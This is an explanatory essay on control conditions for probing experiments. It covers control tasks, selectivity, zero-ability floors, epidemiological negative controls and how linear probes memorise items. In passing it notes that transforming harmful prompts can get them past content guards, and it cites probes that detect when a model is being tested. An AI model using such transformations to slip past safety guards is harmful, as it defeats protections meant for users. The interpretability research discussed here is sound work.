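# Choosing control conditions for probing experiments when the confound depends on the model's ability

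## What a probe's score means and why it needs a control

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry a given piece of information. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. In a language model, each layer produces a long list of them, called a vector, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). People can't read these vectors by eye, but if a simple classifier can tell from the vector alone whether a sentence is in the past tense, the vector must contain something that goes along with tense. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the earliest of these studies to 2015, when researchers tried the idea on static word vectors. Work on translation systems, sentence vectors and image models followed over the next two years, and researchers now routinely use probes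 to study large language models.

Finding something that goes along with tense is a weaker result than finding tense itself, and most of the difficulty lies in telling the two apart. The target is the information an experimenter hopes to find, and a confound is anything else that can raise the probe's score. A control is a further measurement that estimates how high the score would be without the target.

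### From labelled inputs to a score

The work starts with a set of inputs and a label for each. The experimenter runs the model on every input and saves the activation vector at one layer and one token position, often the last token, because the model has by then processed all the text before it. The model's own weights stay as they are. The experimenter then fits the probe, which in the linear case is a weight vector *w*, with one weight for each number in the activation vector *h*, and a constant *b*:

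p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so *p* can be read as the probability of a positive label. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. The vector *w* defines a direction in activation space, and the probe ranks inputs by how far their activation vectors extend in that direction. After fitting, the experimenter computes the probe's score on held-out test items.

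In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, reason through questions step by step, and saved its activations at each token it generated. They labeled a vector positive if copying it into a second run, where the model was told to answer the same question immediately, made the model answer correctly. They fitted a separate probe for each of 25 tasks. Because vectors from one chain of reasoning resemble each other, they split the data by question into five folds and scored each fold with a probe fitted on the other four. The average AUROC at layer 29 was 0.84.

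AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, if a probe gives two positives scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a positive with a negative. The positive at 0.9 scores above all three negatives, and the one at 0.4 scores above all but the negative at 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

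Accuracy on the same five scores is three out of five if the experimenter counts everything above 0.5 as positive, but four out of five if the cutoff is 0.35. AUROC doesn't require a cutoff because it depends only on the order of the scores. It also handles unbalanced classes better than accuracy does. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, an average of 17% of LLaMA's vectors were positive, so a classifier that always answered "negative" would be right about 83% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

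### Carrying a probe from one condition to another

Researchers often want to probe inputs that differ from those on which the information is easy to find. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied content guards, which are models that read a prompt and return a verdict of safe or unsafe. Transforming the text of a harmful prompt can get it past a guard. They wanted to know whether the guard had failed to represent the content or had represented it and still returned "safe". They fitted a probe to distinguish harmful from benign plain prompts, then scored it on the guard's activations for the transformed versions. A probe fitted in one condition and scored in another without refitting is called a transferred probe.

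Zhang and colleagues regard fitting a new probe in each condition as circular. A probe refitted on transformed prompts can succeed by using any difference between the harmful and benign sets, even if the guard recovered none of the content. A probe transferred from plain text keeps its original direction, so it succeeds only if the transformed harmful and benign prompts differ along that direction. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that the guard recovered the content.

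A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may hold the information in another direction, at another layer, or in a form no linear probe can pick up. Zhang and colleagues therefore report a condition where the transferred probe fails as "unmeasured" rather than concluding that the guard decoded nothing. Some loss in transfer is normal even when the two conditions have much in common. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each LLaMA probe on the other tasks, the average score was 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between tasks of different types.

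### Why a raw score is ambiguous

A probe's score means little without something to compare it with. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. Even a nearly perfect score can mislead. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, fitted probes to tell whether a model was facing a test or an ordinary user. Her test prompts came from standard benchmarks and her user prompts from chat logs, and she matched the two sets for length. The probe classed 98.8% of the benchmark prompts as tests and none of the chats. She then rewrote chat prompts in the layout of a benchmark, for instance as multiple-choice questions, and the same probe classed 94.5% of them as tests because it had picked up the layout. When she fitted a new probe on data in which layout no longer predicted the label, it misclassified 7.2%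 of the rewritten chats.

Devbunova's confound was a property of the inputs, whereas Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had pointed out a confound in the probe itself. They worked with ELMo, an earlier language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. Their task was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 tags in all. A probe might do well at this because ELMo's vectors encode grammar, or because the probe has learned to identify each word and output the tag that word usually had in the fitting data.

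To see how well a probe could do by recall alone, they built a control task. They assigned a random tag to each word type, or distinct word in the vocabulary, and kept that tag wherever the word occurs. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the corpus is tagged as an adverb. They drew the tags in roughly the same proportions as the real ones, so that the two tasks would have a similar balance of labels. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its tag.

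A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A multi-layer perceptron with one hidden layer (MLP), a small neural network that can learn more complicated rules, reached 97.3% and 92.8%. On real tags alone the two probes look interchangeable, yet the MLP could memorise nearly everything put in front of it. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

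Selectivity is therefore 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. It also varied between layers of the same model. At ELMo's second layer, the linear probe did slightly worse on real tags than at the first (96.6 against 97.2) but had a selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer. How much a probe can memorise therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, which matters for any control that changes the activations.

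### The argument over control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to the design of the control task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same tag. Removing this ambiguity and assigning tags at random leaves a task that hardly resembles language. Its best solution is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag a word had in the fitting data, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues ask why experimenters should penalise memorisation when so much of knowing a language consists of it.

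They also rejected the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it". If probing means estimating how much information the activations hold about a label, the best probe is the most accurate one. For comparison, they proposed control functions, which remove something from the activations, such as everything except the word's identity, and measured how much information about the label is lost.

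Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction by splitting up the probe's loss. With T for the label and R for the activations,

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where H(T) is the uncertainty in the labels, I(T; R) the information the activations hold about them, and KL the distance between the probe's predictions and the best possible ones. H(T) is fixed, so a low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. They also argued that control tasks and control functions have nearly the same error. Their empirical support for this is thin: across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was between 0.09 and 0.16 in three languages. That is on a par with the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of either criterion, which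 was their yardstick, but it is low.

The objection by Pimentel and colleagues is strongest against using selectivity to choose probes. It also shows that subtracting 71.2 from 97.2 does not separate the memorised part of the score from the rest, because real tags and random tags are not equally easy to memorise. The control task is still useful as a warning that memorisation could account for much of a score.

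Researchers still use control tasks and selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as part of the ordinary method. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses three sets of shuffled labels per task and divides the difference between the real and control scores by the control score. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses selectivity to measure whether a concept is decodable at all. Selectivity is negative on two tasks concerning a word's place in its sentence's grammatical tree, because labels tied to word identity were easier to read from the activations than the true labels.

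The 2019 design could detect memory because the same words occur in the fitting data and the test data. Some of these uses lack that overlap. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each question a fixed random answer from A to D. It reports selectivity above 25 points at one position in the model and below 10 at another. If each question is in only one fold of the data, as seems likely, the probe can't learn its random letter from the fitting data. The control score must then be near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, and selectivity amounts to accuracy minus chance. Belinkov had already remarked that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, omit the control task. They probe for how many times a letter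 occurs in a word and keep every test word out of the fitting data, which they think already rules out memory for words.

### Four kinds of control

Control tasks are one of several controls that randomise the labels. The simplest shuffles the labels and refits the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with ten permutations on a task with two equally likely answers. The average control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probe scored at least 0.9997. For a transferred probe, Zhang and colleagues shuffle the test labels and leave the fitted direction unchanged. Shuffling before the fit produces a nearly constant classifier whose AUROC stays so close to 0.5 that almost any real score would look significant by comparison. Another control replaces the fitted direction with a random one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stayed near 0.5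 at every layer of six models, where fitted probes reached 0.7 or more. All of these controls rule out luck, and some rule out a probe flexible enough to fit anything. None can separate the target from a confound in the inputs, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with layout and length as well as with meaning, so Devbunova's probe would pass even though it reads layout.

Surface-feature baselines address that problem by giving a similar classifier the text instead of the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with four such baselines: counts of single words, counts of words and adjacent pairs, short sequences of characters, and prompt length in characters alone. The probe has to beat the best of these baselines. If it only matches that baseline, the activations have added nothing. However,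 a baseline covers only the features that somebody thought to include.

Another option is to keep the inputs and labels but replace the trained model with one that has the same architecture and random weights. Belinkov notes that even random networks preserve much of the information in their input, which a probe can decode. Comparing the two models' probe scores helps separate what training added to the activations from what a probe could decode without it.

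The remaining kind keeps the trained model and changes the inputs to ones it cannot process. The experimenter needs a measure of ability, meaning how well the model handles a condition's inputs, that does not involve the probe. A guard returns only verdicts and cannot restate a prompt, so Zhang and colleagues measured ability with each guard's base model, the general-purpose language model underneath it. They recorded how often the base model could recover the plain text from each transformation and treated a rate of zero as zero ability. They then scored the transferred probe in the zero-ability conditions and used the results to set a floor, a score that any other condition must exceed before it counts as evidence. They describe this as in the spirit of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

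### The case for inputs the model cannot process

A zero-ability condition is appealing because it seems to remove only the model's understanding of the text. Randomising the labels breaks their link to the prompts, a surface-feature baseline replaces the activations, and an untrained network replaces the model. A zero-ability condition keeps all three. The probe has the same weights, fitted on the same plain prompts, and the experimenter scores it on the same hundred harmful and hundred benign items in the same surrounding template. If the harmful prompts are longer than the benign ones, they generally still are after the transformation. If searching through layers for the best score inflates the result, it inflates the floor too.

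With a zero-ability condition, the experimenter also doesn't have to guess what the confound might be, as they would to build a surface-feature baseline. If the probe scores 0.65 where the model decodes nothing, something other than decoded content accounts for that score. This comparison also catches cases that a significance test misses. Zhang and colleagues found conditions that passed a shuffled-label test, even one that accounted for length, but scored barely above conditions with no decoded content to find.

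This argument depends on the assumption that removing the model's understanding removes the target and leaves the confounds unchanged. That is plausible for length, but some confounds may also depend on the model's ability to process the input. For example, a probe that identifies a prompt from the fitting data can identify its transformed version only if the model still represents the two as alike. If the confound disappears along with the understanding, the experimenter would be measuring the floor where the confound is absent and using it to judge conditions where the confound is present.

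## What a control must share with the condition it checks

Before running any control, an experimenter can often tell that a floor will miss a confound. The first step is to list every explanation for a high score other than the target and ask whether each would still raise the score if the model could not process the input. A zero-ability condition covers only the explanations that would, so its floor omits the others, however carefully the experimenter measures it.

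### Sorting the rival explanations

Zhang and colleagues fit a probe on plain harmful and benign prompts, then apply it to transformed ones. Prompt length is an easy case as a confound, because differences in length mostly survive the transformation and a model's activations can vary with the number of tokens even when the model cannot understand the text.

Length matters more in some datasets than in others, and researchers can measure its effect without running a language model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests probes on XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. A classifier given only the length of each prompt had an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance. A classifier given counts of single words reached 0.679, and the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931.

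Word choice is harder to classify than length because whether it depends on the model's ability varies with the transformation. If the words stay visible, the cue survives, and a text classifier can use it without any model. If the transformation hides the words, the probe can use them only when the model recovers them, so the cue depends on ability.

Wrapper text is the template or instruction around each item, which the model usually gets in plain form. It is a confound only if it differs between the two classes, and then even a model that has learned nothing can pass the difference on to the probe. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a test on networks with random weights, in which transferred probes scored 20.6–28.9% on new text with numbered sentences but only 11.1–12.2% on the same text without the numbers. The probes had picked up a cue that requires no ability,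 though the numbering may not explain the whole drop, because removing the numbers also shortened the input and shifted the token positions.

Exploiting class imbalance doesn't require any ability from the model either, because a classifier can always answer with the more common label. Experimenters can correct for this by arithmetic or avoid the problem by using AUROC. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) scores transferred probes by how far they exceed the share of the most common label in the test set. For one Llama model, a probe for correct answers exceeded that share by 18.9 percentage points on average within a dataset and by 15.2 points when transferred to another.

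Topic recognition is different because the model has to work out at least roughly what a prompt is about. If the harmful prompts mention explosives and the benign ones mention baking, a probe can separate them by subject without any information about intent. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* appear to have a similar problem. On OR-Bench, a second set of prompts by other authors, they reached 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier, although the intervals overlapped for one of the four model families. At their default threshold, the probes for the base models also flagged about a third of the benign requests that sound dangerous. The probes were partly detecting how harmful a prompt seems, and the model can represent that for a transformed prompt only if it recovers some of the text.

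The table sorts these explanations and two kinds of item memory, which is success from recognising a particular item instead of reading the target.

| Rival explanation | What it needs in order to raise the score | Present at zero ability? | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Activations that vary with the number of tokens | Mostly yes | The transformation makes all prompts equally long |
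| Wrapper text | A plain template that differs between classes | Mostly yes | The transformation covers the template too |
| Class imbalance | A metric that rewards the more common label | Yes | None, but AUROC removes it everywhere |
| Word choice | Words that go with one label | Only if the words stay visible | – |
| Topic recognition | A model that recovers the subject | Mostly no | Names or keywords remain in plain text |
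| The probe's item memory | Activations like those of the same item in the fitting data | Mostly no | Unchanged fragments give the item away |
| The model's memory of published test items | A model that recognises an item from its training | Mostly no | The training data include the transformed version |

### Memory in the probe and memory in the model

The probe acquires its item memory during fitting. An activation vector has thousands of numbers, and the fitting data may contain only a few hundred prompts, so the fitted direction can reflect peculiarities of individual prompts as well as harmfulness. Suppose one of the harmful prompts in the fitting data is about picking a lock. If the model processes the transformed version of that prompt well enough, the activations resemble those for the plain version, and the probe gives it a similarly high score. The score would be high even if the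 prompt's label had been arbitrary, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

A model may have seen the lock-picking prompt many times in training, because benchmark prompts circulate online, often with their labels or with papers that discuss them. Its activations could then carry something like familiarity, or a link to lists of unsafe requests. Either would help a probe separate harmful prompts from benign ones if only the harmful ones are well known.

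The probe's memory and the model's memory need different remedies. An item-level holdout keeps every version of a test item out of the data used to fit the probe. This removes the probe's memory, because the fitted weights then contain nothing specific to that item. It doesn't remove the model's memory, because a probe fitted on some famous prompts can learn to respond to familiarity and then score other famous prompts highly. To remove the model's memory, the experimenter needs prompts that nobody published before the model's training ended. New prompts still require an item-level holdout, since a probe can memorise an unpublished prompt as easily as a published one.

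The effects of both kinds of memory usually disappear at zero ability, because neither the probe's weights nor the model's training can help with an item that the model can't connect to its original.

### The two conditions for a negative control

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they study treatments that weren't assigned at random. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) mentions a study of influenza vaccination that used hospital admissions for injury as a check. A vaccine can't plausibly prevent injuries. If vaccinated people are still admitted for injuries less often, they must differ from unvaccinated people in some other way, perhaps in their general health, and that difference could also explain part of the vaccine's apparent benefit.

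Such a check is a negative control. Political scientists and economists use a closely related check called the placebo test. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes it as a search for an association that should be absent if the study's assumptions hold.

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, brought the term "negative control" into wide use in epidemiology and set two conditions. A control outcome must have no causal link to the treatment, and it must share the bias structure of the real outcome, so that the same hidden factors distort both. In a vaccine study, injuries meet the first condition because the vaccine doesn't affect them. They meet the second only if the hidden factors that make vaccinated people healthier also protect them from injury. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls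 and how to use them*, say that a variable that fails the second condition cannot serve as a negative control in this framework.

Lipsitch and colleagues took the idea from laboratory experiments, where researchers leave out a key ingredient and check that the effect goes away. A zero-ability condition leaves out the model's understanding. Experimenters choose it to meet the first requirement, since content that the model hasn't decoded can't raise the probe's score. But it can violate the second requirement, that the control share the bias of the condition it checks, because removing understanding also removes topic recognition and item memory.

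Bots and colleagues recommend listing the sources of bias, finding candidates that meet the first condition, and then checking each candidate by hand against the second. They also suggest deciding beforehand how close the match has to be. For some purposes, it may be enough that a hidden factor shifts the control and the real outcome in the same direction. A floor needs a closer match, because the experimenter uses it as the number to beat, and a confound that is present but weaker in the control makes that number too low.

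It is easy to skip checking that a control shares the bias of the variable of interest. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls in which only 4.3% explained why the control should share that bias. They also say that nobody can fully verify this assumption in observational data, although researchers have proposed methods. Probing experimenters are better placed to check it because they can create new inputs and refit the probe on different items.

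Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, question using the bias in a control as a direct estimate of the bias in the real comparison. This requires what they call "bias equivalence", which they consider probably unrealistic. The control can have a small bias when the relation under study has a substantial one, and a result near zero can come from two biases that cancel. Similarly, a floor close to 0.5 doesn't show that the tested condition is free of confounds.

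### Calibrating against many controls

Some epidemiologists don't require each control to match the condition it checks. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, tested three study designs on drugs that, as far as anyone knew, did not cause the harm in question. They had enough data for 34 of the 37 such drugs they found for acute liver injury, and for 46 of the 67 they found for bleeding in the upper digestive tract. At the usual threshold, about 5% should have shown a significant effect by chance, but 50% did in the liver study and 72% did in each of the two bleeding studies.

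They chose the drugs by checking product labels, a reference book and the literature for evidence of a causal link, which corresponds to the first condition. Instead of checking the second for each drug, they treated the biases as draws from a normal distribution and estimated its mean μ and standard deviation σ from the controls. For a new drug with estimated effect *y* (on a logarithmic scale) and standard error τ, the usual test statistic is *y*/τ. The calibrated one is

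z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

The formula subtracts the typical bias and adds the spread of the biases to the ordinary uncertainty. For example, the antidepressant sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2 for bleeding (p < 0.001). Many of the control drugs had odds ratios just as high, so the result is much less striking than it looks from the p-value.

To compute a floor over many zero-ability conditions, the experimenter collects scores from conditions where the target is absent, estimates their average and spread, and checks whether a new score stands out. The bias in the tested condition must come from the same distribution as the biases in the controls, but it does not have to match the bias in any single control exactly. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, state this assumption for their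 own method and concede that they are not certain it holds.

If a confound grows with the model's ability, its size on ciphers the model can't read is a poor guide to its size on ciphers where the model recovers most of the text. Adding more unreadable ciphers gives a more precise estimate of the average confound at zero ability, not of the confound at the ability level being checked.

Hwang and colleagues simulated a comparable failure. They generated data with a hidden confounder and counted how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect. Without calibration, only 31% of intervals did. Calibrating with five controls that shared the confounder raised this to 79% when the confounder affected every outcome equally and to 91% when its effects varied at random. Calibrating with five controls that lacked the confounder raised it only to 36%, and using 30 of them added about one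 percentage point. These intervals also stayed narrow, averaging 0.13 in width, compared with 0.44 and 0.50 for the controls that shared the confounder, so the result would have looked both precise and calibrated.

Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, proposes a calibration method for sets in which only some controls are valid. It uses a mixture of two normal distributions instead of one. This could help if a few controls were faulty, but it would not obviously help if every control lacked the same confound, because the set would then contain no valid controls for the method to find.

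### What goes into the reading and the floor

A little algebra shows how large the error can be. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, contributions to it don't simply add up, so it helps to switch to another scale. Take a random positive example and a random negative one, and subtract the negative's probe score from the positive's. AUROC is the chance that the difference is above zero. If the difference follows a normal distribution, this chance depends only on its mean divided by its standard deviation. Calling that ratio *R*,

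AUROC = Φ(R)

where Φ(R) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *R*. An *R* of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, an *R* of 1 to 0.84 and an *R* of 2 to 0.98.

Let *a* stand for the model's ability in a condition. The probe's reading there is roughly

R(a) = S + C(a) + M(a)

*S* is the contribution of surface cues such as length, which don't depend on ability. *C(a)* is the contribution of the target content, and *M(a)* is the contribution of confounds that depend on ability, such as item memory. Adding the three terms is reasonable for a linear probe, whose score before the sigmoid is a weighted sum of the activations. The sum is still an approximation, because the spread of the scores can differ between conditions and a transformation that changes prompt lengths also changes *S*.

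At zero ability the same formula gives the floor, S + C(0) + M(0). Subtracting it from the reading leaves

R(a) − R(0) = [C(a) − C(0)] + [M(a) − M(0)]

The surface cues cancel, as intended. The experimenter wants the first bracket and gets the sum of both.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that surface cues contribute 0.3, content 0.4 and item memory 0.6 in the tested condition, and that only the surface cues remain at zero ability. The resulting scores would all be plausible in a probing paper.

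| Condition | S | C | M | R | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ability control | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Tested condition | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| Tested condition if the model decoded no target content | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

The tested condition scores 0.90 against a floor of 0.62. An experimenter who attributes the difference to content credits content with 1.0, when it contributed 0.4. The error is worse in the last row, where the probe scores 0.82 with no target content at all. Because that score is well above the floor, the experimenter would wrongly report finding target content.

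The last row is also the floor she needed. A matched control lacks the target but has the confound at the same strength as in the condition of interest. Here it would score 0.9 on the *R* scale, and subtracting that from 1.3 gives the correct 0.4.

Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith (2017), in *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*, found the same arithmetic in epidemiology. To study the effects of smoking in pregnancy, researchers often use the father's smoking as a control, since it should reflect the same family background but not affect the womb directly. But data on fathers often come from the mothers and are less accurate. In a simulation where neither parent's exposure had any effect, a hidden confounder gave each an apparent effect of 0.140, and subtracting one from the other correctly left zero. When 10% of the control's values were wrong,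 its apparent effect fell to 0.093, and the subtraction left 0.046. When half were wrong, the control was pure noise with an apparent effect of zero, so the whole 0.140 remained as a false effect of the mother's exposure. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that researchers can use such controls as part of a body of evidence but shouldn't use them to calculate the size of an effect.

Plotting the reading against the model's ability at a transformation doesn't separate decoded content from the confound either. *M(a)* rises with ability, so item memory alone could produce the rising curve we would expect if the probe were reading decoded content.

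### When the floor is too high

The opposite error occurs if *C(0)* is above zero, because the floor then contains some of the target. This can happen even when the model has failed every ability test. A model that cannot write out the original text may still represent a few of its words or its general tone, which could be enough for a probe to tell harmful from benign. The model may also have some ability that the test missed, since zero successes in 100 independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

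Suppose *S* is again 0.3, there is no item memory, and content contributes 0.2 in the supposed zero-ability condition. The floor is then 0.5, or an AUROC of 0.69, instead of 0.3. A tested condition where content contributes 0.4 reads 0.7, so the experimenter credits content with 0.2, half its real contribution. If content also contributes 0.2 in the tested condition, the reading equals the floor and she dismisses content's contribution.

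The two errors can also offset each other. The floor is too low by M(a) − M(0) and too high by C(0), and if these are equal, it is correct by accident. We can't tell from the floor alone which error is larger, so a plausible value doesn't show that the floor is correct.

### When to use a zero-ability floor

A zero-ability floor is the right choice when the remaining rival explanations still apply at zero ability. An experimenter can often arrange this in advance by keeping all versions of the test items out of the fitting data, writing new prompts, and choosing harmful and benign prompts on the same topics. *M(a)* should then be small, and the floor works as intended.

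If the zero-ability inputs use a cipher that the model fails on, the model could still pick up some of the content. Replacing each letter with a random one keeps the length and spacing but destroys the message, so *C(0)* is close to zero whatever the model can do. But the random text may resemble the tested condition less closely, which can change *S*.

A zero-ability floor can still rule out readings when ability-dependent confounds remain. If *C(0)* is negligible and the confound doesn't shrink as ability grows, this floor is no higher than the one a matched control would give. A reading that doesn't clear it wouldn't clear the matched control's floor either, so the experimenter can stop there. Clearing it doesn't rule out item memory or topic recognition, and only a control that contains those confounds can distinguish them from the target.

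## How a probe remembers items, and why better processing strengthens the memory

Zhang and colleagues score their plain-text probe on transformed versions of the same 200 labeled prompts they used to fit it. The probe's memory of those items can therefore raise the score. A linear probe can have such a memory even though it only computes a weighted sum.

### Why a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels

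Datta and colleagues chose a single linear layer for their letter-counting probe partly because it has "the lowest possible capacity for memorization". A linear probe can memorise less than more complicated probes, but how much it can memorise also depends on the length of each activation vector and how many items the experimenter fits it on.

On a flat sheet of paper, a linear classifier separates points labelled positive from points labelled negative with a straight line. Three points can be labelled in eight ways, and a line can produce all eight as long as the points don't lie on one line themselves. Four points can be labelled in 16 ways, of which a line can produce at most 14. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it can't produce are those in which one diagonally opposite pair is positive and the other pair is negative.

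Thomas Cover, an information theorist, published the general count in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. For *p* points in *N* dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the number of labellings that a linear classifier can produce is

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

A probe with a constant *b* effectively has one extra dimension, so the sheet of paper counts as *N* = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 for four points. The formula assumes the points are in general position, meaning any *N* or fewer of them are linearly independent.

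If there are no more points than dimensions, the sum in brackets is 2^(p−1) and the total is 2^p, which is every possible labelling. The probe can then interpolate, meaning it can fit all its data perfectly whatever the labels are. This ability declines gradually once the points outnumber the dimensions. With 200 dimensions, a linear classifier can still produce almost every labelling of 300 points, exactly half the labellings of 400 points, and almost none of those of 500.

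Llama Guard 3, one of the two guards Zhang and colleagues studied, is based on Llama 3.1 8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions. They fitted their probe on 200 prompts, so there were about twenty times as many dimensions as prompts, and they note that the fit interpolates.

The figure of 4,096 probably overstates the room available, because real data rarely fill the space they are in. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that such data are usually not in general position. They show that the number of points a linear classifier can handle depends on how many dimensions the data span, not on the number of entries in each vector. If 200 activation vectors spanned only 50 dimensions, a linear probe could produce almost none of their possible labellings.

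Interpolation concerns only the fitting data, so a probe could fit 200 arbitrary labels perfectly and still do no better than guessing on the 201st prompt. Extra dimensions can also help with new inputs, but for a different reason. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, with enough dimensions, even very complicated targets become linearly recoverable from random features.

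### What each item leaves in the weights

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and its solution shows where the memory is. Let *xᵢ* be the activation vector of item *i*, *yᵢ* its label (+1 or −1), *pᵢ* the probability that the fitted probe gives to the correct label, and λ the strength of the penalty. At the solution,

w = (1/λ) × Σ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ

The weight vector is thus a sum of the activation vectors in the fitting data, with a plus sign for positive items and a minus sign for negative ones. If one of the prompts is about picking a lock, its vector is one of the terms. When the probe scores a new vector, it in effect compares that vector with every fitted item and adds up the results. A vector that closely resembles the plain lock-picking prompt gets a large positive contribution from that term. Items that are hard for the probe to classify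 have a low *pᵢ* and so a bigger share of the sum, so unusual prompts tend to contribute most to the weight vector.

If the penalty is very strong and the classes are balanced, every *pᵢ* stays close to one half and all items get equal shares. The probe then points from the average negative vector to the average positive one. Researchers also compute this class-mean difference directly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) computes such differences from 15 prompts with worked examples and 15 without, then adds them to a model's activations to steer its answers. Because all items count equally, we can easily work out how much a class-mean-difference probe remembers.

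### The size of the memory

Suppose the activation vector of a plain item is

x = yμ + u

where μ is the content direction, which all items share up to the sign *y*, and *u* is everything peculiar to the item, such as its subject and wording. The squared length of *u* is *s²*. Assume that the *u* vectors of different items are unrelated and spread evenly over *D* effective dimensions. An experimenter who fits the probe on *n* items, half of them positive, gets

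w = (1/n) Σ yᵢ xᵢ = μ + (1/n) Σ yᵢ uᵢ

(This is half the difference between the class means, but the factor of a half doesn't affect the ranking.) The first part is the direction the experimenter wants. The second part is the memory, which contains 1/*n* of each item's peculiarities, with the sign of its label.

The transformed version of the same item is

x' = c·yμ + r·u + v

Here *c* is the share of the content that survives the transformation, *r* is the share of the item's identity that survives, and *v* is noise with squared length *t²*. We can leave out any offset common to all transformed items, such as the effect of a fixed wrapper, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

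An item's margin is its score multiplied by its label, *y*(*w* · *x'*), which is positive if the probe puts the item on the correct side. To find the average margin, multiply out the two expressions. The content in *w* meets the content in *x'* and contributes *c*|μ|². If the item was in the fitting data, its own trace (1/*n*)*yu* also meets *r·u*, which contributes *r·s²/n*. The other products average out to zero. So the mean margins are

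seen items: c|μ|² + r·s²/n

unseen items: c|μ|²

The scores also vary around these means. The squared length of *w* is about |μ|² + *s²/n*. The random part of a transformed item, *r·u* + *v*, has squared length *r²s²* + *t²*, spread over *D* dimensions, so the variance of the score is

σ² = (|μ|² + s²/n)(r²s² + t²)/D

The scores of a random positive item and a random negative one differ by twice the margin on average, and the variance of the difference is 2σ². The ratio *R* from the earlier decomposition is therefore √2 × margin/σ, and

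AUROC = Φ(√2 × margin/σ)

The surface term *S* is zero here, the content term *C(a)* is √2·*c*|μ|²/σ, and the memory term *M(a)* is √2·*r·s²*/(*nσ*).

As a model gets better at processing prompts, *c* and *r* tend to rise together. If it decodes the lock-picking prompt, its activations reflect that the request is harmful, and also that it concerns locks and is phrased in a certain way. If it decodes nothing, both *c* and *r* are close to zero. How well a probe learns random labels also depends on the model's processing. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), probes learned random word labels much better from a trained network than from an untrained one.

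### A worked example

Suppose |μ|² = 1, *s²* = *t²* = 100, *n* = 100 and *D* = 200. Each item's peculiar part is then ten times as long as its content part, but the peculiar parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel in the average. What remains of them in *w* has squared length *s²/n* = 1, the same as the content part.

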